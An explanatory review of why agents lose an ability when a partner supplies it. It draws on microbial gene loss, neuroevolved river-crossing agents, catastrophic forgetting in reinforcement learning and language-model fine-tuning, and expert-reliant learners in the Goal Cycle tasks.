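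How fast an unused ability decays also depends on whether the traits behind it have other uses. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, simulated 1,000 individuals over 50 generations in which none used a certain ability. It decayed quickly if the traits behind it served no other purpose, and more slowly if they also contributed to something still in use. When the extent to which traits were shared could also evolve, the unused ability tended to become separate from what was still in use, and then decayed faster.

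A river-crossing exploiter still has to approach Resources and avoid water, so selection preserves the parts of its network that do this. But four of its 36 connections feed only the output that controls its response to Stones. Barnes and colleagues changed every weight in each offspring by a random amount with a variance of 0.01. Over 20,000 turnovers of the population, a weight not under selection would typically drift about 14 units, compared with 0.1 in a single step. Selection still affects these four weights, since a network that starts building again beside a builder loses fitness, but it does not favor keeping them near their old values.

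Neutral decay could therefore follow adaptive loss in the same population. A mutation that stops the building spreads because it saves the cost of Stones, and later mutations damage the remaining skill without affecting the score. If so, an exploiter should need little retraining soon after it stops building and much more later. Measuring how much retraining it needs to recover the skill at several points after the loss would test this.

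### The Black Queen hypothesis

In *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) give the best-known biological account of why selection can favour losing an ability that a neighbour supplies. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which every player tries to avoid but somebody has to hold. The hypothesis concerns functions that use resources, are essential to the community, and are "leaky", meaning that some of the benefit unavoidably reaches neighbours. Individuals that stop performing such a function save those resources and still benefit from neighbours that perform it. Morris and colleagues call the individuals that stop "beneficiaries" and those that continue "helpers".

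The main example is *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the sea. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile seawater enough builds up within hours to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Related bacteria have a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide, and their common ancestor with *Prochlorococcus* probably had it too, but none of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes sequenced by 2012 contained it. *Prochlorococcus* survives because other microbes destroy peroxide to protect themselves. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so when these microbes remove it from their cells, they also remove it from the surrounding water.

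The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean, and a cell without it needs only about 0.2% less iron. But Morris and colleagues calculated that if growth rose in proportion and nothing else opposed the change, the descendants of one mutant could make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus*, some 10²⁵ cells, in less than 125 years.

Beneficiaries do not necessarily harm their helpers. Morris and colleagues think the word "cheater" fits only when the beneficiary and helper compete for the same scarce resource. Many of the microbes that remove peroxide feed on organic matter, some of which *Prochlorococcus* produces, so these microbes may even benefit when it thrives. Similarly, a builder in the river scores 0.7 whether or not its partner uses the bridge. A helper can therefore support an exploiter indefinitely without any pressure to stop.

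In 2012, Jacintha Ellers and colleagues reviewed many cases in which one species had lost a trait because another species provided what the trait used to supply. They called this compensated trait loss, and noted that it can go unnoticed while the relationship lasts. A species can also lose a trait because the trait has become useless. *Phenotypic Microdiversity and Phylogenetic Signal Analysis of Traits Related to Social Interaction* gives a possible example in bacteria from wet sediment, where the ability to swarm across surfaces may be dispensable if there is enough water to swim. A bacterium would suffer from its neighbours' disappearance if it had lost a function they still performed, but not if it had lost swarming for this reason.

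### Bacteria that stopped making their own nutrients

Biologists infer the history of *Prochlorococcus* from genomes and present-day physiology. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, observed a comparable loss as it happened. They used *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that can make all 20 of the amino acids it needs to build proteins. Eight populations evolved in a medium containing all 20, and eight in a medium with none. Each day the researchers moved about 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where they multiplied to about a million over about ten generations. The experiment ran for 2,000 generations.

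At several points, the researchers tested whether 1,000 colonies from each population could grow without added amino acids. Among the populations that evolved with amino acids supplied, every colony tested could do so up to generation 500. Four of these eight populations contained colonies that could not by generation 1,000, and six did by generation 2,000. By then, the dependent strains had lost the ability to make ten amino acids on average, and some could make none of the 20.

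Much of this loss was adaptive. The dependent strains outcompeted their ancestor when the medium contained amino acids, but did worse than it when the medium lacked them. D'Souza and Kost also put individual mutations from these strains into the ancestor. Of seven mutations that made it dependent, four also made it grow better when amino acids were supplied. The other three had no clear effect on growth and may have spread by chance or been useful only in combination with other mutations.

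The researchers, not a partner, supplied the amino acids in this treatment. But dependent strains also appeared in three of the eight populations that received none, where they reached 1% or 2% of cells. These strains must have got their amino acids from neighbouring cells. In later tests, dependent strains from both treatments failed to grow alone without amino acids, but grew well when the researchers added bacteria from the same population that could still make them.

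A partner can also supply too little for an agent to benefit from losing the ability. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) made *E. coli* mutants by deleting one gene for making an amino acid at a time. They put small numbers of the mutants among normal cells in chambers 40 micrometres wide, then measured the growth of individual cells under a microscope.

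| Source of the missing amino acid | Mutant's growth rate per hour | Normal cell's growth rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in the medium | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Leaked by normal neighbours | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The mutant gained 0.06 from dropping the gene when the medium supplied the amino acid, and lost 0.47 when only neighbours did. If these are c and b, the threshold is 0.06/0.53, or about 11%, so a mutant that moved between the two conditions would benefit overall only if it spent at least 89% of its time in the supplied medium. Ramesh and colleagues estimated that normal cells would have to leak about 25 times as much for the mutants to outcompete them on leakage alone.

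D'Souza and Kost's results look more favourable to dependence, but their bacteria lived in shaken liquid, where nutrients spread more evenly, and had evolved together for many generations. Dependent strains from the supplied medium generally grew better beside the able bacteria they had evolved with than beside their ancestor. Either the dependent strains had become better at taking amino acids from those neighbours, or the neighbours had come to release more. Ramesh and colleagues studied new mutants among neighbours they had not evolved with.

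### Why loss often stops short

Even in the supplied medium, dependent bacteria never exceeded 20% of any population that D'Souza and Kost sampled. At generation 2,000, they made up 0.6% to 7.5% of the populations that contained them. If losing the ability was an advantage, one might expect every cell to have lost it.

The advantage of losing the ability shrinks as more individuals lose it, because they use up a supply that fewer are producing. D'Souza and Kost mixed dependent and able strains at ratios of 1:100 and 100:1, and the rarer type gained ground in both cases. They suggest that dependent cells grow quickly on the amino acids in the medium, exhaust them, and then rely on their neighbours, whereas able cells can keep growing for longer. In the chambers that Ramesh and colleagues used, mutants also grew more slowly when more of their nearest neighbours were mutants. Growth was 7% to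 12% lower for each 10% rise in that share.

The river payoffs show where such a process would stop in a large population of builders and non-builders that meet in random pairs. A builder always scores 0.7. A non-builder scores 1.0 if it meets a builder and 0.5 if it does not, so non-builders do better when builders make up more than 40% of the population, and builders do better when they make up less. The population therefore settles at 40% builders and 60% non-builders. Everyone then averages 0.7, the same as a builder scores alone, so the opportunity to exploit others has left nobody better off, and the non-builders can no longer cross unaided.

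The actual river-crossing experiments kept the two agents in separate populations, which removes this limit on the exploiter's side. F's networks keep building no matter how many of B's networks stop, so B's entire population can lose the skill. Morris and colleagues likewise predict that when a species' helpers belong to other species and do not compete with it, the dependent type should completely replace its ancestor. Loss then stops only at the last helper, which would have nobody to rely on if it quit.

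Even that last check can fail for a time, because selection acts on present scores, not on what will happen once help runs out. Agents D and F both stopped crossing before D evolved to build again. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* also notes that adaptive gene loss does not guarantee that dependent and able types will continue to coexist.

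### How both sides can become dependent

If only one skill can be lost, usually one partner loses it and depends on the other, but if there are several, each partner can lose a different one. If Ana does all the cooking and Ben does all the paperwork, each may eventually be unable to do the other's job, even though neither job needs two people.

*The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* argues that when a microbial community relies on many leaky functions, no single lineage is likely to keep them all. For example, suppose two agents start with the same n skills, and a coin toss decides which of them loses each skill. Both end up dependent unless every toss goes the same way, which has a probability of 2/2ⁿ. The chance of mutual dependence is therefore 50% with two skills, 75% with three and 99.8% with ten.

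Simulations support the general idea. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of how microbes come to feed one another, describes a simulation in which every individual could at first make three essential products and could lose each ability at random. Seven new types evolved, one for every possible combination of one, two or three losses.

But which partner loses a function may depend on earlier losses. Morris and colleagues suggest that an organism that has already lost one function gains proportionally more from losing the next, because the same saving is a larger share of its reduced needs. Losses would then accumulate in the same organisms, leaving a few helpers to perform many functions for everyone else. They compare this to "shooting the moon" in Hearts, where a player wins by taking all the bad cards. Whether partners end up relying on each other or one relies on the other for everything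 depends on how strong this tendency is, which may differ between systems.

### Why agents don't simply switch

One objection to this argument is that selection should preserve the ability to build and only restrict its use, because an agent that builds when alone and exploits its partner otherwise should do better than one that always builds or one that never does. If it is alone in a tenth of its runs and its partner always builds, it averages 0.97, compared with 0.95 for an agent that never builds and 0.7 for one that always does.

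This is right about the payoffs, but the agent needs a way to detect which situation it is in. The river-crossing networks have no input for a partner. They also have no memory, so they cannot wait a while and then build if nobody else has.

Switching may also reduce the conditional agent's payoff. Its lead over the non-builder in this example is only 0.02, or qb, so a reduction of more than that per run would put it behind. *E. coli* already follows a conditional strategy, making less of an amino acid when the medium supplies it. Yet mutants without the gene for making the amino acid grew 7% faster in that medium. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to production that the normal cells do not completely shut off.

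A perfect switch would reduce c to zero and so remove the reason for adaptive loss, but it would not prevent neutral decay. Lancaster and Masel (2009) point out that a switched-off ability and one destroyed by mutation give identical results in the short term, though only the switched-off ability can return. While a partner is always present, selection favors neither, so broken copies accumulate.

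A lost ability can be hard to regain. Lindahl, Berruga-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, took 59 strains of *E. coli*, each missing one gene needed to make amino acids, and looked for new mutations that would restore growth without supplements. They found such mutations in only ten of the strains, although their method could detect mutants as rare as about one in 14 billion cells. The missing genes had been deleted completely, which is harder to undo than most damage. A river-crossing network can lose the right weight on a connection but never the connection itself, which may be why D was able to evolve bridge-building again.

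The agent therefore needs some solo experience as well as a cue, and the timing of that experience matters. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) explain in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* that selection compares individuals only within a generation. If conditions change more slowly than that, selection does not directly favour flexibility, even where flexibility would be better in the long run. They show that flexibility can still evolve as a by-product. An agent that spends 900,000 generations with a partner and then 100,000 alone has been alone for 10% of its history, but q was zero until the solo period began, and the skill may already have been lost by then.

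## How the loss compares with catastrophic forgetting

A single neural network can lose a skill while learning something else, even without selection acting on a population. If an agent trains alone and then with a partner, the loss of its solo ability looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a later task ruins performance on an earlier one. *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues, 2021) makes this connection for the river-crossing agents and tests neuromodulation (temporarily switching off parts of a network) as a response. The comparison fits some agents well, but it doesn't fit cases where training rewards the loss.

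### How a network overwrites a skill

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The network processes an example, and the training program measures the error and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Forgetting then happens in four steps:

1. The network learns task A, which sets its weights to values that work for A.
2. Training moves on to task B, and examples of A stop.
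3. Some of the weights that A relies on also affect the output on B, so gradient descent changes them to suit B.
4. Performance on A falls, but with no examples of A, the program measures no error there and never corrects it.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the chance that an agent builds a bridge is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 whenever the agent is at the river and x₂ is 1 only when it is alone. The agent first trains alone, with inputs (1, 1) and a target of 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally from 0 to 0.5, at which point the agent always builds.

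The agent then trains with a partner that builds every bridge. Its inputs are now (1, 0) and its target is 0. Each step lowers each weight by half the error times that weight's input.

| Steps with the partner | w₁ | w₂ | Chance of building with partner | Chance of building alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
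| Many | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The agent has lost half its solo ability, although the network could represent both behaviours. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, it would always build when alone and never build beside the partner. Gradient descent converges to these values if a solo example follows each partnered one. After ten such rounds, w₁ is about 0.03 and w₂ about 0.97.

The damage depends on how much the agent's inputs overlap between the two situations. If the inputs were (0, 1) when the agent is alone and (1, 0) when it is with the partner, partnered training would not affect the solo skill. If they were (1, 0) in both cases, the solo skill would disappear completely, and no choice of weights could produce both behaviours. The river-crossing agents are close to the second case because they have no input for a partner.

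*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work on catastrophic forgetting from 1989 by McCloskey and Cohen. In 1995, Anthony Robins studied rehearsal, in which a network keeps practising old examples. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes moving weights away from their old values, more heavily for weights that mattered more to the old task. In the example above, both weights matter equally to building alone. The penalty would keep w₁ closer to 0.5, so the agent would sometimes build needlessly beside its partner. Unlike rehearsal, the penalty would never push w₂ up to 1.

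### The case for calling solo loss forgetting

The argument has three premises: an agent encounters different states in partnered training than it does alone, solo episodes stop when partnered training starts, and the same weights control behaviour in both situations. If all three are true, partnered training will change weights that the solo skill needs, and no solo examples will correct the damage.

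Some of the best evidence about the first premise comes from agents without partners. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on a four-stage job when it could already do the last two stages. While learning the first two stages, it rarely reached the last two and forgot how to do them. It ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers also trained it to copy its old actions in stored states from the later stages, it completed the whole job 80% of the time.

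A helpful partner can keep an agent away from certain states in the same way. A river-crossing agent whose partner always finishes the bridge first seldom stands at an open river holding a Stone. But an agent can lose a skill even if it visits the same states as before, because the best action may have changed. A lone agent at an open river should build, while an agent with a reliable partner may do better to wait. This is like the two-weight example with identical inputs, where the loss is greatest.

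The second premise depends on how the experiment is run and how reliable the partner is. In the river-crossing experiments, solo runs stopped once coevolution began, but agent D still got something like solo practice because its partner, G, often failed to help.

*MEAL* (2025), a set of tests for agents that learn one task after another, offers some support for the third premise. It includes an Overcooked agent that trains with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. With ordinary training, the agent forgot sharply whenever a new partner arrived, and in one kitchen it barely delivered any soup. Giving it a separate output layer for each partner did not fix this. The separate layers seemed to help only when combined with a method that also protected the rest of the network, which suggests that much of the damage was in weights the agent used with every partner.

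### Agents that forgot their part of a recipe

Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition*, tested directly whether team training damages skills that agents already have. They hoped to speed up team training by first teaching the members parts of the job. In their version of Overcooked, a team has to chop a tomato, put it on a plate and serve it. One source task covered chopping and plating, and another covered serving. The full recipe also required passing the tomato and the plate between the two sides of the kitchen, which neither source task covered and which earned no reward by itself.

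The researchers trained four versions of the agents for each source task, combined them into 16 teams, and used reinforcement learning to fine-tune each team on the full recipe. They periodically retested the agents on their source tasks and found that performance fell as team training continued. Each team seems to have had two agents, one from each source task. If so, the retests measured how well each agent performed alone.

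Fosong and colleagues suspect that the loss was caused by entropy regularisation, rather than by a new skill displacing the old ones. Entropy regularisation is a common addition to reinforcement learning that gives an agent a small bonus for being unpredictable, so that it keeps exploring. The bonus is largest when the agent is equally likely to take any action. At the start of team training, neither agent earned a reward until one had learned to pass the tomato. Until then they could gain only the bonus, so both would have drifted towards acting at random. This drift can be very destructive, because an agent choosing at random among five actions makes ten correct moves in a row only about once in ten million attempts.

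If this explanation is right, the loss is still catastrophic forgetting, but unlike in the two-weight example, the agents learned nothing in place of the skills they lost. The same loss could happen with a partner that does all the work. If the team earns the full reward whatever an agent does, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, and the bonus again pushes it towards acting randomly.

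Penalising agents for departing from their source-task behaviour slowed the forgetting. A more elaborate version raised this penalty in situations that resembled an agent's source task and encouraged exploration elsewhere. Under this version, performance on the source tasks fell quickly at first and then recovered. These results fit the entropy explanation, but the same penalty would also slow ordinary overwriting. Repeating the experiment with the entropy bonus turned off would be a better test.

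### Where the comparison breaks down

In the two-weight example, w₂ never changed during partnered training because its input was always zero. Gradient descent does not change a weight that has no effect on the current task. Mutation changes even the weights that the agent is not using, so an evolved agent can lose a skill that shares no weights with anything it is learning.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found something similar in a small language model. They trained it on arithmetic puzzles using either GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, or evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to all the weights and moves the model towards those that score well. The puzzle scores were close, at 56% and 53%.

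Under evolution strategies, the model had nearly stopped improving at the puzzles after about 200 rounds, but its score on an older test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10%. Under GRPO, the older score was stable. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had, and GRPO had left around 95% of the weights practically unchanged. The experiment tracked only one old task, and evolution strategies combine their random changes into one model instead of keeping a population of different models. Even so, the old skill kept declining after the new learning had nearly stopped, which looks more like drift than a result of learning something new.

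A population can also preserve a skill that its best member has lost. An exploiter's population of 25 networks might still include a few builders. If so, selection could restore bridge-building much faster than mutation could produce it again. This may be how D recovered after both it and F had stopped crossing. Running each of the 25 networks alone would show whether any builders were left.

In an ordinary forgetting experiment, a network that learned the new task would score just as well if it also kept the old one. The most important difference with a partner is that dropping the old skill can itself raise the score, which is adaptive loss. Methods that protect old weights would then work against the reward. There are also agents with nothing to forget, such as exploiters that were paired with a partner before they had learned to build.

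Partners also change, whereas a typical forgetting experiment has a fixed second task, and the network's weights settle once it has learned that task. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) points out that an agent in a group faces a continual learning problem as its peers update, even if the rules of the game never change. Its weights may therefore keep changing long after they would have settled with a fixed partner.

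### Forgetting past opponents

Competitive coevolution has a well-known version of this problem, in which populations repeatedly discover, abandon and rediscover the same strategies. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) explains how this can happen. Suppose predators use strategy A, which works well against the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators respond with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the prey go back to B and the predators go back to A. Each change helps against the current opponents, but both populations end up using the strategies they started with.

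Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. Under plain coevolution, the robots did no better against opponents from the distant past than against current ones. Repeated forgetting would produce this result, but so would never improving at all.

The researchers also tried the Generalist algorithm, which evolves robots against some opponents and discards changes that make them worse against the rest. With it, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against current prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, so they had kept or improved their ability to catch the earlier prey.

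Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared a version of this algorithm with three methods that keep an archive of past opponents and reuse them in training, much like rehearsal. They ran each method ten times. All four methods produced better robots in the long run, but the archive methods had periods of decline, while the Generalist algorithm improved the robots consistently. In a final test against the best prey from all four methods, Generalist predators averaged 0.57, and predators from the simplest archive method averaged 0.28. Training against old opponents therefore worked less well than checking each change against opponents that the robots had not trained on.

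An agent that is no longer alone can lose the ability to act alone, just as it can lose its defence against an opponent it no longer meets. But in a cycle, the old opponent returns and selection rebuilds the defence. An exploiter with a reliable partner may never be alone again, so nothing rebuilds its solo skill while the partnership lasts.

### What recent work on language models adds

Forgetting has become a practical concern with language models because developers keep training them on new tasks. Several studies have found that supervised fine-tuning damages a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or another model, while in reinforcement learning it learns from scores on its own answers.

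Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, science, logic or coding, then tested it on all four. On average, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on the trained subject and lowered it by 5.1 on the others. Reinforcement learning raised it by 6.8 points on the trained subject and by 2.3 on the others. In the worst case, supervised fine-tuning on science cut accuracy in logic from 31% to 10%.

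One explanation is that a model has to change less to learn from its own answers than to imitate someone else's. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the amount of forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task move from its original ones, and that learning from its own answers keeps this distance small. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to the use of the model's own answers rather than to other features, such as an explicit penalty for changing. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in one small model, reinforcement learning also preserved more of the internal components the original model used.

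*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning is more prone to forgetting than reinforcement learning because it reinforces only the strategies in the examples. But one of its fine-tuned models, trained on examples from a larger model in the same family, beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a difficult science test. A model from a different family forgot much more after training on examples from the same source.

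In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach raised a more serious challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated some of the earlier experiments and found that much of the forgetting came from the training settings. In a tool-use task, smaller training steps and smaller batches of examples lowered the model's score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved more than 9 points on its earlier abilities. In another experiment, well-chosen settings let supervised fine-tuning match the gains of GRPO with essentially no forgetting.

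The main comparison was with self-distillation, another method that trains a model on its own answers, and there the choice of method still sometimes mattered. On bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on earlier abilities by 9.9 points even with settings chosen to limit forgetting, while self-distillation lowered them by 5.4. It seems likely that training a model on its own answers makes forgetting easier to avoid, but that the earlier comparisons exaggerated the difference.

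Joshi and colleagues also cast doubt on whether large weight changes explain forgetting. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning moved the weights more than 200 times as far as reinforcement learning, and Abdi and colleagues saw a similar contrast with evolution strategies. But Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved between training runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. Which weights change, and in what direction, may matter more than how far they move.

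Reinforcement learning does not always protect an agent's solo ability, since the robot arm and the Overcooked agents both learned by reinforcement and still forgot. Zhu and colleagues restate a theorem from *RL's Razor* for a simplified case with pass-or-fail rewards, in which reinforcement learning settles on the successful policy closest to the starting policy. If the reward depends only on whether an agent crossed the river, an agent that already succeeds by building has little reason to change. But if the reward also includes a penalty for Stones, as in the river-crossing experiments, an agent beside a reliable builder can get the top score only by giving up building.

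### A software fault that looked like forgetting

An agent can also suddenly lose old abilities for reasons unrelated to learning or memory. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that improves by rewriting the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and the code that passes messages between them. The model's weights never change. They saved copies of the agent during training and ran each on the same 80 tasks.

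| Saved copy | Tasks solved | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 38 | 7 |
| After round 2 | 37 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 42 | 6 |
| After round 4 | 6 | 66 |
| End | 43 | 5 |

In the fourth round, most runs crashed because one of the agent's updates had made the software produce messages in a format that other parts of the system could not read. Only 14 runs finished without an error, and the agent solved 6 of those tasks. From the scores alone, the agent would appear to have forgotten nearly everything, but the score recovered at once when a later update corrected the format.

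The final agent still failed four tasks that it had solved at the start. The researchers suggest that newly added rules and checks can make the agent take a longer, more fragile route than the one that used to work. An agent can therefore lose old abilities even when none of its weights change.

A similar fault could easily affect a solo test. If an agent's software requires a message from its partner, removing the partner may make the software crash or wait forever, even though the agent could do the task alone. Solo tests should therefore count crashes separately from failed attempts.

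### Separating the explanations

Researchers can find out why an agent lost its solo ability by repeating the partnered training with one thing changed.

| Change to the training | Likely cause of the loss if solo ability now survives |
|---|---|
| Freeze the partner so that it stops learning | The partner's continual changes |
| Keep the partner present but idle | The partner's help |
| Turn off the entropy bonus | Drift towards random behaviour |
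| Make the agent's own work free of cost | A reward for dropping the skill |
| Mix in stored solo episodes | Overwriting, with no solo examples to correct it |

The causes can act together, so more than one change may help. Freezing the partner can stop the agent's weights from moving continually, but a frozen partner that always builds still rewards the agent for not building. In an evolving population, making Stones free would remove the reward for dropping the skill but wouldn't stop neutral decay.

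Replaying stored episodes works well against forgetting in language models. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while mixing in some of their own earlier answers. In the hardest case, replay at a 10% budget cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 0.65, and a 1% budget cut it to 2.3. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that replaying old data greatly reduces forgetting, but that some forgetting remains because a model's capacity is limited.

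How the solo episodes enter the training matters for this test. If the agent only learns to copy its old actions in stored solo states, its reward for working with the partner stays the same. If it runs new solo episodes that count towards its score, this makes the ability to act alone more valuable. That may be a good remedy, but it cannot show whether the agent originally lost the skill through overwriting or because it was rewarded for dropping it.

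If replay preserves solo ability and the partnered score stays high, the network had the capacity for both behaviours and only lacked solo examples. If the partnered score falls as solo ability improves, the two behaviours may conflict. In the two-weight example with identical inputs, equal practice in both situations would leave the agent building about half the time in each. More practice would not fix this, because the agent has no way to detect its partner.

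## Reliance on expert partners and the effect of practising alone

Reinforcement learners do not always learn to use a partner's help when it is available and act alone when it is not, though an agent that can see its partner could in principle do both. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) trained novices beside experts that already knew the task. One novice learned to solve the task alone, then stopped doing so as it came to rely on the experts. Mixing solo episodes into its training prevented this loss.

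### The Goal Cycle task

Goal Cycle is a 13-by-13 grid with three identical goal tiles, placed at random in each episode. An agent earns 1 point for the first goal it reaches and 1 for each later goal it visits in the correct order, repeating the cycle until the episode ends. It loses 1.5 points for visiting a goal out of order. The map doesn't show the order, so an agent has to find it by trial and error or by watching another agent.

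Three goals can be visited in only two cyclic orders, so an agent's second goal has an even chance of being right. This guess earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. An agent that keeps guessing loses points and would do better to stop after one goal. But a single guess reveals the order, so an agent that remembers the result is ahead after one more goal. Exploring raises the score only if the agent can use what it finds, which makes the skill hard to learn alone.

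The experts have no inside information and share no rewards with the novice. Each agent's colour shifts from red to blue as it collects points and returns to red when it makes a mistake, so the novice can see which agents are doing well.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets little from such a demonstration. In policy-gradient methods, the size of each update depends on the reward the agent receives, so a novice that earns no reward learns nothing from watching an expert. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict what the agent will see next, given its current view and action, using the average prediction error as an auxiliary loss. With this loss, an expert's unexpected move changes the network even if the novice earns no reward. This encourages the network to represent what the experts are doing, but does not reward copying them.

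Most novices trained with this loss eventually outscored the experts. A simpler loss, for reconstructing the current view instead of predicting the next one, also helped, though less. Novices with neither loss never scored more than 1 point, nor did agents that trained alone with the prediction loss. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the goals, then followed once the order was clear. They were exploiting the expert, which took the penalties for finding information that both used. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong goals, novices no longer learned to rely on experts.

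### How the solo skill disappeared

Ndousse and colleagues repeatedly tested one novice with experts and alone. For about the first 500,000 episodes, it mostly explored for itself and did well in the solo tests, even though every training episode included experts. After that, its score with experts kept rising while its solo score fell. It had learned to follow experts when they were present and to avoid exploring when they were absent.

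This may be partly because the novice sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, so at any given moment an absent expert can look the same as one out of view. During training, waiting made sense because an expert would soon appear. The network has a memory and could have learned to recognise when no expert was coming, but it never trained in an episode without one. As in catastrophic forgetting, training with experts could then have changed how the novice behaves alone.

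Training with experts gave the novice a skill that it probably would not have learned by itself. With more of the same training, it lost that skill, and its solo score fell well below its earlier level. But it may have ended up little or no worse at acting alone than if it had trained only alone, because agents trained that way never got past the first goal.

The reliant novice may also still have the skill but not use it, since we can't tell whether an agent that does not explore still could. The researchers did not retrain the novice alone, so we don't know how much training it would need to recover. They also documented the decline in only one training run.

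### Mixing solo and social episodes

To prevent the loss, Ndousse and colleagues took the same novice at about 500,000 episodes and switched its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. It kept its solo skill and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. With experts, it scored about as well as the version that had kept training with them in every episode. It also matched that version approximately on a four-goal task with new experts, so it had not lost the ability to learn from others.

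In theory, an agent should be able to have both abilities. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* points out that the best policy in a world with other agents is at least as good as the best policy without them, because an agent can always ignore the others. This assumes that the others do not get in the agent's way, whereas F got in B's way at the river. The argument also establishes only that a suitable policy exists, and training may not find it, as the fully social novice shows.

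The mixed training began before the solo skill had declined, so it shows that practice can preserve a skill but not that it can restore one.

### An expert that disappears partway through

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) removed the expert during an episode instead of leaving it out of whole episodes. Their task, GoalCycle3D, is a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with hills, obstacles and at least four goals. Agents may follow the correct order in either direction, so a random order is right one time in three with four goals and one time in twelve with five. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order from the start.

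The training method, expert dropout, gives the bot a small chance at every step of vanishing from the agent's view or reappearing. Training began with an average of 20 such switches per 1,800-step episode, and the rate later ranged from 2 to 40. An agent can score by following the bot while it is visible, but after the bot vanishes, the agent can keep scoring only if it remembers the order or can work it out. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards memorizing the order while the bot is present, which would earn nothing extra if the bot never left.

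The researchers trained agents with one ingredient missing at a time, using ten runs for each version.

| Missing ingredient | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | Scored zero and learned to avoid the goals |
| Memory | Scored zero |
| Attention loss, which trains the network to predict the expert's position | Scored zero |
| Expert dropout | Learned to score sooner, but could not continue after the expert left |
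| Gradual increase in difficulty | Hardly learned in complex worlds |

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that agents learned faster without dropout. Training for recall therefore slowed learning, at least early on.

To test recall, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran ten consecutive trials of 900 steps each, with the expert present only in the first. Their best agent, trained with dropout, continued to do well for several trials after the expert left, although its training episodes were only as long as two trials. An agent trained without dropout failed as soon as it was alone.

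### A high score that requires failing alone

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure cultural transmission, meaning how much an agent gains from an expert and retains after the expert leaves, as

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, never present, and present for the first half of the episode. A pure follower matches the expert while it is there and scores nothing otherwise, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and then remembers perfectly has a CT of 1.

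An agent that never outscores the expert can reach a CT of 1 only if it scores zero when the expert never appears. An agent that matches the expert under all three conditions has a CT of 0, as does one that always fails. CT is useful for studying how agents learn from others, but a high CT is not evidence that an agent can act alone.

In a small, flat world with four goals, an agent trained with dropout went through four phases. It explored without much success, learned to follow (CT near 0.75), learned to remember (CT near 1), and finally learned to find the order of the goals by experiment. In the last phase, CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent no longer needed the expert. Ndousse and colleagues' novice moved in the opposite direction, from independence to reliance. Dropout may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different penalties and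 learning algorithms.

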